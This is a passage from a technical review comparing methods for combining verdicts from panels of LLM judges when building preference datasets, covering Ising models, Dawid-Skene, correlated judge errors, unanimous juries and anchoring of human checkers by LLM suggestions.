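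Their example has three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. One judge is a coding expert and the other two are generalists:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's scores | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus scores | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, and each generalist does so 15% of the time. If a builder pools the three judges' comparisons, A beats B in 31% of them, and collecting more only makes the wrong answer look more certain. BT-sigma can't represent the expert's reversal, because σ changes how far apart the responses are but not their order.

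Yu and colleagues' model reveals the conflict, but its consensus still ranks the buggy answer first, and the builder has to know which judge is the expert. The model is therefore more useful for finding pairs that need a specialist than for producing labels automatically.

The method also suits leaderboards better than most preference datasets. Its confidence intervals rely on judges comparing the same items repeatedly, and the number of hidden scales can be at most the number of judges minus one or the number of items minus two, whichever is smaller. A fixed set of 20 chatbots can therefore support several scales, but a prompt with two responses supports none. The program must also estimate the positions of each new prompt's responses from scratch. The method needs no gold labels, and on four real sets of LLM evaluations, Yu and colleagues report that it predicts unseen comparisons better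 than pooled scores or a single sensitivity per judge.

### Models that allow dependent judges

The models so far still assume that each judge errs independently once the truth and the judge's own preferences are fixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues drop this assumption with an Ising model, which physicists originally used for neighbouring magnets that tend to align. Let J_j be 1 if judge j votes for label 1, and 0 otherwise. For each true label,

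P(votes) is proportional to exp(sum of h_j × J_j over all judges + sum of W_jk × J_j × J_k over all pairs of judges).

The h values describe each judge's own tendency to vote 1. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies would suggest. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the couplings differ by label, the best rule also includes a term for each pair of judges, because agreement between two particular judges is then evidence about the answer.

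In the paper's three-judge example, assuming independence reverses the answer. Judges 1 and 3 nearly always vote alike, and judge 2 usually opposes them. When the votes are 0, 1 and 1, the correct calculation gives label 0 a probability of 96%. A calculation that uses the judges' true error rates but assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 97%.

The example is contrived, though. That combination of votes occurs about once in 400 items, and judges 1 and 3 are wrong more than 80% of the time. Over all possible votes, the published probabilities imply an accuracy of 83.8% for the independent rule and 86.2% for the best rule, which amounts to reversing judge 3's vote.

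A theorem in the same paper is more worrying for large panels. It considers judges who are each right more than half the time, but on a fixed share of the items with label 1, nearly all of them are wrong at once. A rule that assumes independence gets these items wrong however large the panel is. In this model, judges agree strongly only when the label is 1, so a better rule would assign label 1 whenever they agree strongly, whichever answer they agree on.

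Preference data would rarely contain that clue. When builders shuffle the responses, "A" and "B" are arbitrary names, so there is little reason to expect judges to agree more strongly when A is better. The version with the same couplings for both labels is therefore the more natural choice for preference pairs.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct. These are the accuracies:

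| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, same couplings for both labels | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, couplings differ by label | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The Ising models beat majority vote by 8 to 25 points, using 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items and no gold labels. The largest gain is probably weak evidence that modelling dependence between judges helps. About half of the summaries in that task are correct, yet the majority is right only 56% of the time, which suggests that the judges share a strong lean towards one verdict. A model can correct such a lean by learning each judge's error rates, and the weighted vote recovers 17.6 points this way without modelling dependence. The Ising models beat the weighted vote by about 6 to 10 points. This gain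 is much larger than any other method in this section achieves without gold labels, but none of the three tasks involves choosing between two responses.

Ising models also need a fairly large panel. Three judges can produce only eight combinations of votes, which give seven independent frequencies. With three judges, the model with shared couplings has ten unknowns and the one with separate couplings has 13, so the votes can't determine them. With ten judges, there are 1,023 frequencies for 66 or 111 unknowns, and the number of items becomes the limit.

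The fitted couplings can help a builder choose judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest coupling in all three tasks, which is a reason not to give both a full vote. But choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independence. On the relevance task, the average coupling was 0.38 between judges from different companies, compared with 0.40 among the three Claude models.

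Latent-factor models attribute the dependence between judges to a hidden property of the item, such as a confident tone, that influences several judges at once. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when this influence is weak, such a model is approximately an Ising model with the same couplings for both labels. Li reports that CARE (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also models the judges' biases and correlations without gold labels.

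### Learning from the text

The methods above see only the votes. SkillAggregation also reads the text that the judges assessed. Sun and colleagues train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict how each judge will vote on an item. All its predictions must pass through a single pair of numbers, s_0 and s_1, which add up to 1. For each judge, the program also learns two skills: p_0, the chance of voting 0 when the answer is 0, and p_1, the chance of voting 1 when the answer is 1. The predicted chance that a judge votes 1 is then

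p_1 × s_1 + (1 − p_0) × s_0.

If most judges are better than chance, all their votes are easiest to predict when s_1 tracks the probability that the true answer is 1. The program labels an item by combining s_1 with the actual votes, weighted by the judges' skills. A penalty on large skill values stops overconfident judges from dominating. Combining the votes this way again assumes that the judges err independently, but Sun and colleagues noticed that their judges sometimes made correlated errors.

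With small judges, the best version beat majority vote by 4.9 points on a test of made-up claims in dialogues, 1.3 points on TruthfulQA and 0.5 points on Chatbot Arena. Part of the dialogue gain came from GPT-2 itself, since training it only to imitate the majority vote gained 2.6 points on that test. Sun and colleagues used 250 gold labels per task to choose settings. With only 1,000 unlabelled items, the method didn't reliably beat majority vote.

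Chatbot Arena is the most relevant of the three tests because its labels are human preferences between two responses. The accuracies on it were:

| Method | Small judges | Small judges, both orders | Large judges | Large judges, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.9% | 66.3% | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| Average probability | 63.2% | 66.8% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Dawid-Skene | 64.7% | 66.5% | 70.6% | 71.3% |
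| SkillAggregation | 64.4% | 66.9% | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| Best single judge | 64.7% | not reported | 70.8% | not reported |

Judging each pair in both orders (order-swapping) raised the small judges' majority vote by 2.4 points, about five times as much as SkillAggregation did. Using larger judges gained 6.7 points. Without order-swapping, no method of combining votes clearly beat the best single judge. Anyone building preference data should therefore spend money on better judges and order-swapping before trying a more elaborate model.

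### Learning from gold labels

With some gold labels, a builder can measure each judge's accuracy directly and drop the weak ones. Li used half the labels on JudgeBench's 350 pairs to rate 38 judges and tested on the other half. Majority vote scored 70.4%, log-odds weights 73.9% and the three best judges alone 80.3%. If the judges were independent and Li knew their accuracies, adding weaker judges to the best three with log-odds weights could not lower accuracy. The weighted vote scored more than six points below the best three, which suggests that the weaker judges share mistakes and together outvote the strong ones.

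Li nevertheless argues for keeping every judge when the goal is calibrated probabilities, meaning that the method is right on about 80% of the pairs to which it assigns 80% confidence. Li adjusts the panel's raw probabilities to match the gold labels and measures the result by log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). On JudgeBench, the full panel had a loss of 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the five best judges. On RewardBench 2, with 174 reward models, the full panel had a loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five best.

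The theoretical argument is sound because, with unlimited gold labels, extra votes can't make the best possible prediction worse. But the measured losses are hard to believe. A prediction on the wrong side of 50% has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so an average loss of 0.016 means at most 2.3% of predictions were wrong. Yet the best uncalibrated panel on JudgeBench was wrong on almost 20% of pairs. Calibration can shift confidence and the cut-off between A and B, but it can't normally remove nine-tenths of the errors.

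This may be because the program recorded nearly all the correct answers as the same label, for instance by always storing the better response first. The calibration step could then learn to predict that label regardless of the judges' verdicts. Li's estimate that about 30 gold labels are enough is based on the same losses. Until someone repeats the test with balanced labels, the accuracy results are better evidence, and they favour using a few good judges.

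Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, use human scores to learn how much to trust each judge on each item. Six small judges each give a probability for every possible score, such as 1 to 5. A small neural network looks at these probabilities and assigns weights α_j that add up to 1. The program then combines the probabilities by multiplication:

q(score) is proportional to the product, over all judges, of p_j(score)^(α_j/T), with T = 0.7.

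Suppose two equally weighted judges consider only the scores 4 and 5. One gives 4 a probability of 90% and the other 50%. A simple average would be 70%, but this formula gives 83%. It favors scores that the judges confidently agree on, but it lets one judge nearly veto a score by giving it a probability close to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested JudgeMoE on ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, covering summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation. Its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, against 0.304 for the same judges weighted equally. They did not compare it with a majority vote, since the judges give scores instead of votes. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, and the confidence interval for JudgeMoE's lead over it included zero. With six more combinations, that lead was 0.039 and statistically significant, but JudgeMoE's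 lead over fixed weights that allow for correlated errors was not significant.

JudgeMoE needs human scores both for training and for choosing settings, and the datasets in the main test range from 151 to about 150,000 items. It can also perform much worse than the best member of its pool. On translations, a specialised metric called COMET had a correlation of 0.43 with human scores by itself, but when Liu and colleagues added it to a pool of three LLM judges, JudgeMoE's correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.16. Anyone who trains such a model needs further human labels to check that it beats its best member.

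### Which method suits which data

| Data | Gold labels | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, three or four similar judges | None | Majority vote, with each pair in both orders |
| Separate pairs, five to nine unequal judges | None | Dawid-Skene, with near-identical judges merged first |
| Separate pairs, about ten judges or more, thousands of pairs | None | Ising model with the same couplings for both labels |
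| Separate pairs, any number of judges | A few hundred | The best judge, the best few or log-odds weights, whichever does best on labels held back for testing |
| Several responses per prompt, all compared in pairs | None | BT-sigma, or its hard version if the judges give only verdicts |
| A fixed set of chatbots, compared many times | None | Yu and colleagues' model |
| Numerical scores on one kind of task | Enough human scores to train and test on | JudgeMoE, if it beats the best single judge |

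The evidence for these choices is uneven. The Ising row depends on one paper with no preference data, so a builder should first test it against majority vote on some labelled pairs. Kemeny-Young remains an option if the judges are about equally good and the builder needs a ranking without scores.

A few hundred gold labels are probably more useful than any of the label-free models. With 250 labels, the margin of error for a judge at 80% accuracy is about five points, which is enough to identify a judge at 60% but not to distinguish 80% from 82%. Gold labels can also reveal a mistake that most of the panel shares, which votes alone can't do. Weighting the judges does little to correct such mistakes, and in experiments on LLM panels it recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

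## Experiments on panels of LLM judges

A panel of nine judges costs several times as much as one judge, so it matters how much the extra votes improve accuracy. A panel is usually more accurate than its average member, because voting cancels some individual mistakes. Outperforming its best member is harder, because the weaker judges can outvote that member when it is right.

### The case for panels

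The claim that panels are better than single judges comes largely from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024), which proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller, diverse models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that these panels outperformed single large judges on six datasets. The reasoning is that models with different training should make different mistakes. By the jury theorem, the majority vote of three independent judges, each 80% accurate, would then be nearly as accurate as one judge at 90%.

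Kohli also writes that Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average single judge. This doesn't quite match the first description, but under either description, they didn't compare a panel with its own best member. If that member also beats the large judge, the builder can use it alone. Hu and colleagues did compare their panel of three small judges with its best member, and the panel's vote scored only one point higher.

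### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item, and Kohli treated the most common human label as the gold label. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of the dataset's three parts. MNLI and SNLI have the three labels above, while in AlphaNLI the judge chooses which of two hypotheses fits better. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

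On MNLI, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. If their errors were independent, two average judges would both be wrong on about 11% of items. The correlation Kohli measured implies that both would be wrong on 19%, so when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong 59% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one.

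The effective number of judges turns this correlation into a panel size. Record a 1 for each error a judge makes and a 0 for each correct answer, and let v be the variance of these records. If the judges are independent, the average of k records has variance v/k. If each pair of judges has correlation r, every record also varies together with k − 1 others, and the variance rises to

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r).

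The effective number n is the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much. Setting v/n equal to the expression above gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The mean correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so nine judges have an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, and five have 1.95. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1 / 0.391 = 2.56, so adding any number of similar judges to the nine would add less than half an independent vote.

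Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. The correlation was 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Llama models, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Kohli cites earlier work with similar findings, including a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

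Choosing judges by their measured correlations works better. The least correlated set of five had an effective number of 2.17, almost the same as all nine, and the least correlated set of three had 1.95, about the same as an average set of five. A builder who already has gold labels can therefore get nearly all of the nine-judge panel's independence for about half the price.

But a high effective number doesn't guarantee an accurate panel. Suppose a builder adds a tenth judge that flips a coin. Its errors are uncorrelated with the other judges' errors, so the mean correlation falls to 0.313 and the effective number rises from 2.18 to 2.62, although the new judge adds no information. The effective number is useful for finding redundant judges, but maximising it could select bad ones.

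### The panel against its best member

The table gives Kohli's main results. All rows from the third onwards are accuracies.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
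| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below it on the other three sets. The RewardBench result matters most for preference data because RewardBench is the only one of the four tasks in which judges choose between two responses. The panel misjudged 73 of 1,000 pairs on that task, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

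A builder needs gold labels to find out which judge is best, and the best judge changes with the task. Claude was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but it was right only 68.3% of the time on MNLI, so a builder who had picked it for its results elsewhere would have done 3.7 points worse than the panel. The panel's members averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. Verga and colleagues' claim and Kohli's can therefore both be true. A panel protects a builder who has no gold labels against choosing a poor judge, but it lowers accuracy if the builder could have identified a good one.

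Kohli's figures slightly overstate how good the best judge is, because the same 1,000 items were used to choose and score it. Even if all nine judges were equally good, the top score would be about a point above the average by chance. This could explain a good part of the lead on AlphaNLI, but not the 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

Adding a judge can also make the vote worse. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges raised it by 0.5 to 0.9 points. These gains are 5 to 13 items each, so any one of them might be luck. Accuracy fell only when Qwen3-32B or one of the two Llama models was removed, and these three include the panel's two most accurate judges.

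### What weighting can recover

The last row of the table estimates the result for nine independent judges with the same error rates. Kohli recorded how often each judge confused each label with each other label, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Kohli then simulated nine independent votes 10,000 times per item, taking the majority each time. The estimate differs from the real panel's result by 22.0 points on MNLI and 6.8 on RewardBench.

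Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting close at most 11% of the gap on any of the four sets. Kohli attributes this to the judges rather than the algorithm and concludes that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from such a panel. That conclusion is too strong, because giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and with the right judge it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench.

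Weighting votes by accuracy was also close to a plain majority vote. On MNLI, the most accurate judge gets a weight of 0.718 and the least accurate 0.644, so the five weakest judges still outvote the four strongest. With only two labels, weights this similar can never overturn a majority, which probably explains why the weighted and plain results are identical on AlphaNLI and RewardBench. The log-odds weights from the previous section would differ more between judges, but a single strong judge would still have difficulty outvoting the other eight.

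Kohli's third method weights the judges by their error correlations, which gives redundant judges less influence. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, the best result of any vote, but scored 2.5 points below the plain majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli left it out of the 11% figure because of this instability.

Other methods that allow for dependence between judges have done better elsewhere. Balasubramanian and colleagues got large gains from Ising models, which conflicts with the idea that better aggregation can't help much. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit, because judges from one family are hardly more correlated than judges from different families. That argument is weak, because an Ising model can learn a separate coupling for every pair of judges, and the correlations between pairs in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.161 to 0.603.

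The tasks may explain much of the difference, because a shared lean towards "yes" or "no" is easier to correct than shared mistakes on shuffled pairs. Kohli also reports that CARE, another method of this type, reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. If that meant 25% fewer wrong labels, the panel would reach about 94.5% on RewardBench and 83.3% on SNLI, still about a point below the best judge on each. Running the Ising models on Kohli's votes would be a fairer test than comparing results from different tasks.

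### Ambiguous items and wrong gold labels

Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because the gold label is close to arbitrary on an item where people split 49–49. Kohli chose a third of the inference items from those on which people disagreed most. Of the 51 MNLI items on which all nine judges missed the gold label, 36 came from this group, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

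Wrong gold labels make even independent judges' errors look correlated, because every judge that gives the right answer is counted as wrong. Suppose nine independent judges are each right on 94% of preference pairs, and 2% of the gold labels are wrong. The measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.21, and the effective number of judges would be 3.3 instead of nine. This matters most on RewardBench, where the best judge disagrees with only 45 labels, so a few dozen wrong labels would make a large difference.

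Ambiguity can't explain most of the result on MNLI, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the gold labels should be sound, and the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which removes any other link between the judges. The mean correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060.

Changes to the prompt made little difference either. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' output more random. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

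Position bias may have contributed to the correlated errors on RewardBench. All nine judges tended to favour the first response, and if they all saw a given pair in the same order, this shared bias would make them err together. Kohli replies that the inference tasks have no positions and show similar correlations. This is good evidence that position bias isn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.44 would remain if every judge had seen both orders.

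The comparison with people is less convincing. Kohli estimates that ten people have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three inference sets, about twice that of the LLM panel. For this estimate, Kohli draws ten labels at random from each item's 100, which treats the annotators as interchangeable and hides any groups who read items the same way. A larger problem is that the gold label is the majority label from those same 100 people, so a misreading shared by most of them counts as correct, while one shared by most models counts as a correlated error. A fair comparison would need gold labels from another source, such as experts.

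Kohli's judges are also older than the best models of late 2026. Stronger judges make fewer errors, so a panel has fewer to fix, but the remaining errors could be either more or less similar across judges.

### Preference labels and newer judges

Wedgwood and colleagues compared three judges on a larger set of preference pairs and found that they agreed with one another more often than with people, which supports Kohli's result. On average, each judge contradicted the human label on 30.5% of pairs. Their agreement rate of 82.1% implies that two judges both contradicted the label on about 21.6% of pairs, compared with 9.3% if their errors were independent, which gives an error correlation of about 0.58. Three such judges have an effective number of 1.4 independent judges, and adding more like them could not raise it above 1.7. Part of the correlation comes from the human labels, since one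 person's preference on a subjective question is a noisy standard.

*LLMAdBench*, a dataset about advertisements in chatbot answers, tests a panel of eight judges that includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3. People compared two versions of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and chose A, B or a tie on six criteria such as naturalness and overall preference. The researchers did this for 258 conversations, both with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. These are the accuracies on conversations held back for testing:

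| | Advertisement labelled | Advertisement not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges | 46.4% | 48.7% |
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The panel scores less than two points above its average member and ties with its best, much as on MNLI. A small model trained on the human comparisons beats them all, although it was the weakest judge before training. The comparison is uneven, because the small model learned from the answers of the same pool of people and the eight judges were given none of them. But a builder with a limited budget still has to choose between buying more judges and more human labels, and here the labels helped far more.

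When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the answer, while seven of the eight judges preferred it at the very end. Claude Opus 4.6 had this preference by a wide margin. A majority vote can't remove the preference because most of the judges share it.

A weak member can also make a panel perform worse than its best member. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and asked experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's. On 100 machine-learning research goals with three experts each, GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 50.0%. The three models' majority vote matched it 69.2% of the time.

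This result could occur even if the three judges' errors were independent. Their majority would then be right 74.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5-Thinking alone, because the third judge's vote decides whenever the two better judges disagree, and that judge is no more accurate than random guessing. The measured difference between 69.2% and 75.3% could also be due to chance, since the margins of error with 100 goals are about nine points or more.

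The agreement rates also overstate how well the judges match the experts. Experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments, so a judge that always picked that plan would have agreed with them about as often as the panel did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking, 0.30 for the panel, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude. By this measure the panel ranks second instead of third, but GPT-5-Thinking still ranks first.

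### A case where judges err differently

Judges' mistakes overlapped less in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In this test, a judge reads a long research report or the record of a coding agent's work and decides whether it meets one specific requirement. Two groups of people labelled all 2,458 items separately, then resolved their disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the best judges, yet their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. GPT-5.4 was often too strict about coding, treating optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes failed to notice when the agent had skipped steps.

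The overlap isn't directly comparable with Kohli's correlation, because accurate judges have few errors to share. If the overlap is the number of items both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, and error rates are close to those implied by the published scores, the correlation is about 0.2 for both kinds of item. Three judges would then be equivalent to about two independent judges, compared with 1.7 for an average set of three in Kohli's panel.

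A majority vote might help on the research reports. These figures imply that the majority of the three judges would be wrong on 2% to 6% of items, depending on how often all three fail together, while Gemini alone is wrong on about 5%. Clear requirements and carefully checked gold labels probably both lower the correlation between the judges' errors. Dataset builders could therefore ask a panel several narrow questions about each response instead of one broad question about which response is better, although they would then need a rule for turning the answers into a preference.

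### Repeated votes by one judge

In a cheaper form of voting, often called self-consistency, one judge answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Peng and colleagues tried this with six models on a fifth of their items. It improved accuracy on both kinds of item, more so on the coding records, but nearly all of the improvement came within the first three to five votes.

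Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one judge can only replace its occasional answers with its usual ones. Suppose a judge always gets 80 items out of 100 right, always gets ten wrong, and gets each of the last ten right in 70% of runs. Its expected score is 87 with one vote and 88.4 with five, and more votes can't raise it above 90. If the judge were right in only 30% of runs on those last ten items, five votes would lower its expected score from 83 to 81.6.

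Self-voting therefore helps with unstable judges but not with judges that are consistently wrong. It also doesn't reduce position bias if every run shows the responses in the same order, so for preference pairs it is better to use the second query to test the swapped order. A third and fourth query could go to a different model, which can correct at least some of the first model's consistent errors.

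### Unanimous juries

A panel can also label only the items on which every judge agrees. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) studied this rule for database queries written by language models. They had 15 open models write queries for 82 requests, and counted a query as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. The six best models then judged the 492 queries that the six had written. Ullah and Serwadda tested every possible jury of one to six members, and a jury accepted a query only if all its members voted "correct".

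Unanimity suits this task because wrongly accepting a query, which can corrupt an analysis unnoticed, is worse than wrongly rejecting one, which sends it to a person. Each extra juror can only reduce the number of queries accepted, both correct and wrong. If each juror accepts 90% of the correct queries and 30% of the wrong ones, three independent jurors would together accept 73% of the correct queries and 2.7% of the wrong ones. Three jurors who always made the same mistakes would accept 90% and 30%, the same as a single juror.

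Ullah and Serwadda report that small unanimous juries of strong models reduced false acceptances while still passing many good queries, and that the choice of members mattered greatly. The evidence on false acceptances is probably limited, because at least five of the models wrote correct queries for almost all the requests. If 5% of the 492 queries were wrong, each jury's false acceptance rate would be based on only about 25 queries.

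In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Had the judges' errors been independent rather than correlated, about 0.02% would have been wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that a label is correct, but requiring it left about two-thirds of the items without a label.

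Unanimous verdicts on preference pairs may be less reliable still. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, any two of the three judges disagreed about 18% of the time on average. Each split vote accounts for two such disagreements, so the judges must have split on about 27% of preference pairs and agreed unanimously on 73%. Given their individual error rates, between 17% and 29% of the unanimous verdicts must have contradicted the human label. The lower figure applies only if the lone dissenter matched the human label in every split vote. Some of these contradictions will reflect taste or a careless annotator, but a builder who accepts every unanimous label will reproduce all those caused by the judges' shared biases.

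## Experiments on human verification

Finding the mistakes that most of the judges share falls to people. How many they find depends on which items they check and what they see while checking. Builders use four main designs:

- Accept or reject: the checker sees the proposed label and says yes or no, as RABench's two checkers did.
- Correct: the checker sees the proposed label and can change it.
- Label blind: the checker judges the responses without seeing the panel's answer, as in CropBench, and the builder compares the two afterwards.
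- Audit: people check a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, and the other labels stay as they are.

A checker's agreement is stronger evidence if the checker hasn't seen the label. Suppose a panel's label has a 90% chance of being right, which is odds of 9 to 1. A blind checker who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to agree with a right label as with a wrong one, so agreement raises the odds to 36 to 1, or a 97% chance. Now suppose a checker who sees the label first accepts 95% of right labels but also 60% of wrong ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, which raises the chance to 93%.

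A rejection, by contrast, is stronger evidence when the checker has seen the label. In this example, the label still has a 69% chance of being right after one blind disagreement, because the checker is more fallible than the panel. A rejection by someone who saw the label lowers that chance to 53%. A builder who uses blind labels therefore needs a second person to settle conflicts, rather than letting the first overrule the panel.

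The 60% in this example is invented. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of a suggestion someone has already seen, and several experiments have measured it in text labeling.

### How far a suggested label pulls people

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers for the largest of these experiments, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support. Workers chose which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each excerpt, and could choose several or none. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the answer form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition.

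The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose:

| People who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions did not save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the second group also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident. They did not fail significantly more of the questions testing their understanding of the task, so the shift in labels doesn't seem to come from carelessness.

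Some of the shift may be an improvement, since someone working through 20 possible labels will overlook a few that apply, and a list can serve as a reminder. But the label "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 when workers saw GPT-4's list, which is a large increase to attribute to oversights alone. The study can't separate reminders from anchoring because it compares against the unaided crowd, whose members often disagreed with one another.

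LLM suggestions distort two common quality measures. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of right labels it finds, was 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Suggestions also make checkers agree with one another more, because they push everyone toward the same answers. RABench's kappa of 0.57 came from two people who had both seen the merged ranking, so it may overstate how much they would have agreed independently.

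LLM suggestions can also anchor experts. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Cohen's kappa between expert and model averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them.

The experts averaged 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. The gains varied widely, at 18%, 133% and 280% for three of the experts. Choi and colleagues excluded the fourth expert's times because of interruptions, and that expert was slower with suggestions. Each expert also read a different transcript in each condition, so the texts may account for some of the differences in speed.

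All four experts moved towards GPT-4, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Choi and colleagues report a far smaller p-value, but their test treats the paragraphs as independent even though only four people labelled them. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction matches the crowdworker study.

An earlier stage of the same study suggests that reviewers find it easier to delete than to add. Two experts who listed topics without help settled on 27, while two who started from GPT-4's list of 22 settled on 12, mostly by merging or removing its topics. GPT-4's list lacked five topics on the experts' joint final list, including policing and surveillance. People who check a proposed ranking may similarly notice that one response is badly placed without thinking of a quite different order.

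### A study that found less harm

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*. They asked 21 students to label tweets as supporting, opposing or neutrally mentioning government measures, or as unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that then learned from their labels. On 60 test tweets, the three groups matched the experts' labels 71%, 91% and 83% of the time, respectively.

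These figures are weak evidence of whether people catch wrong suggestions, because hardly any suggestions were wrong. On the test tweets, the suggestions in the two assisted groups were right 97% and 94% of the time. These tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers used to build the model, and on tweets held back from its training the model was right only 68% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion from the fixed model would have scored 97%, so the students' changes lowered their accuracy by about six points.

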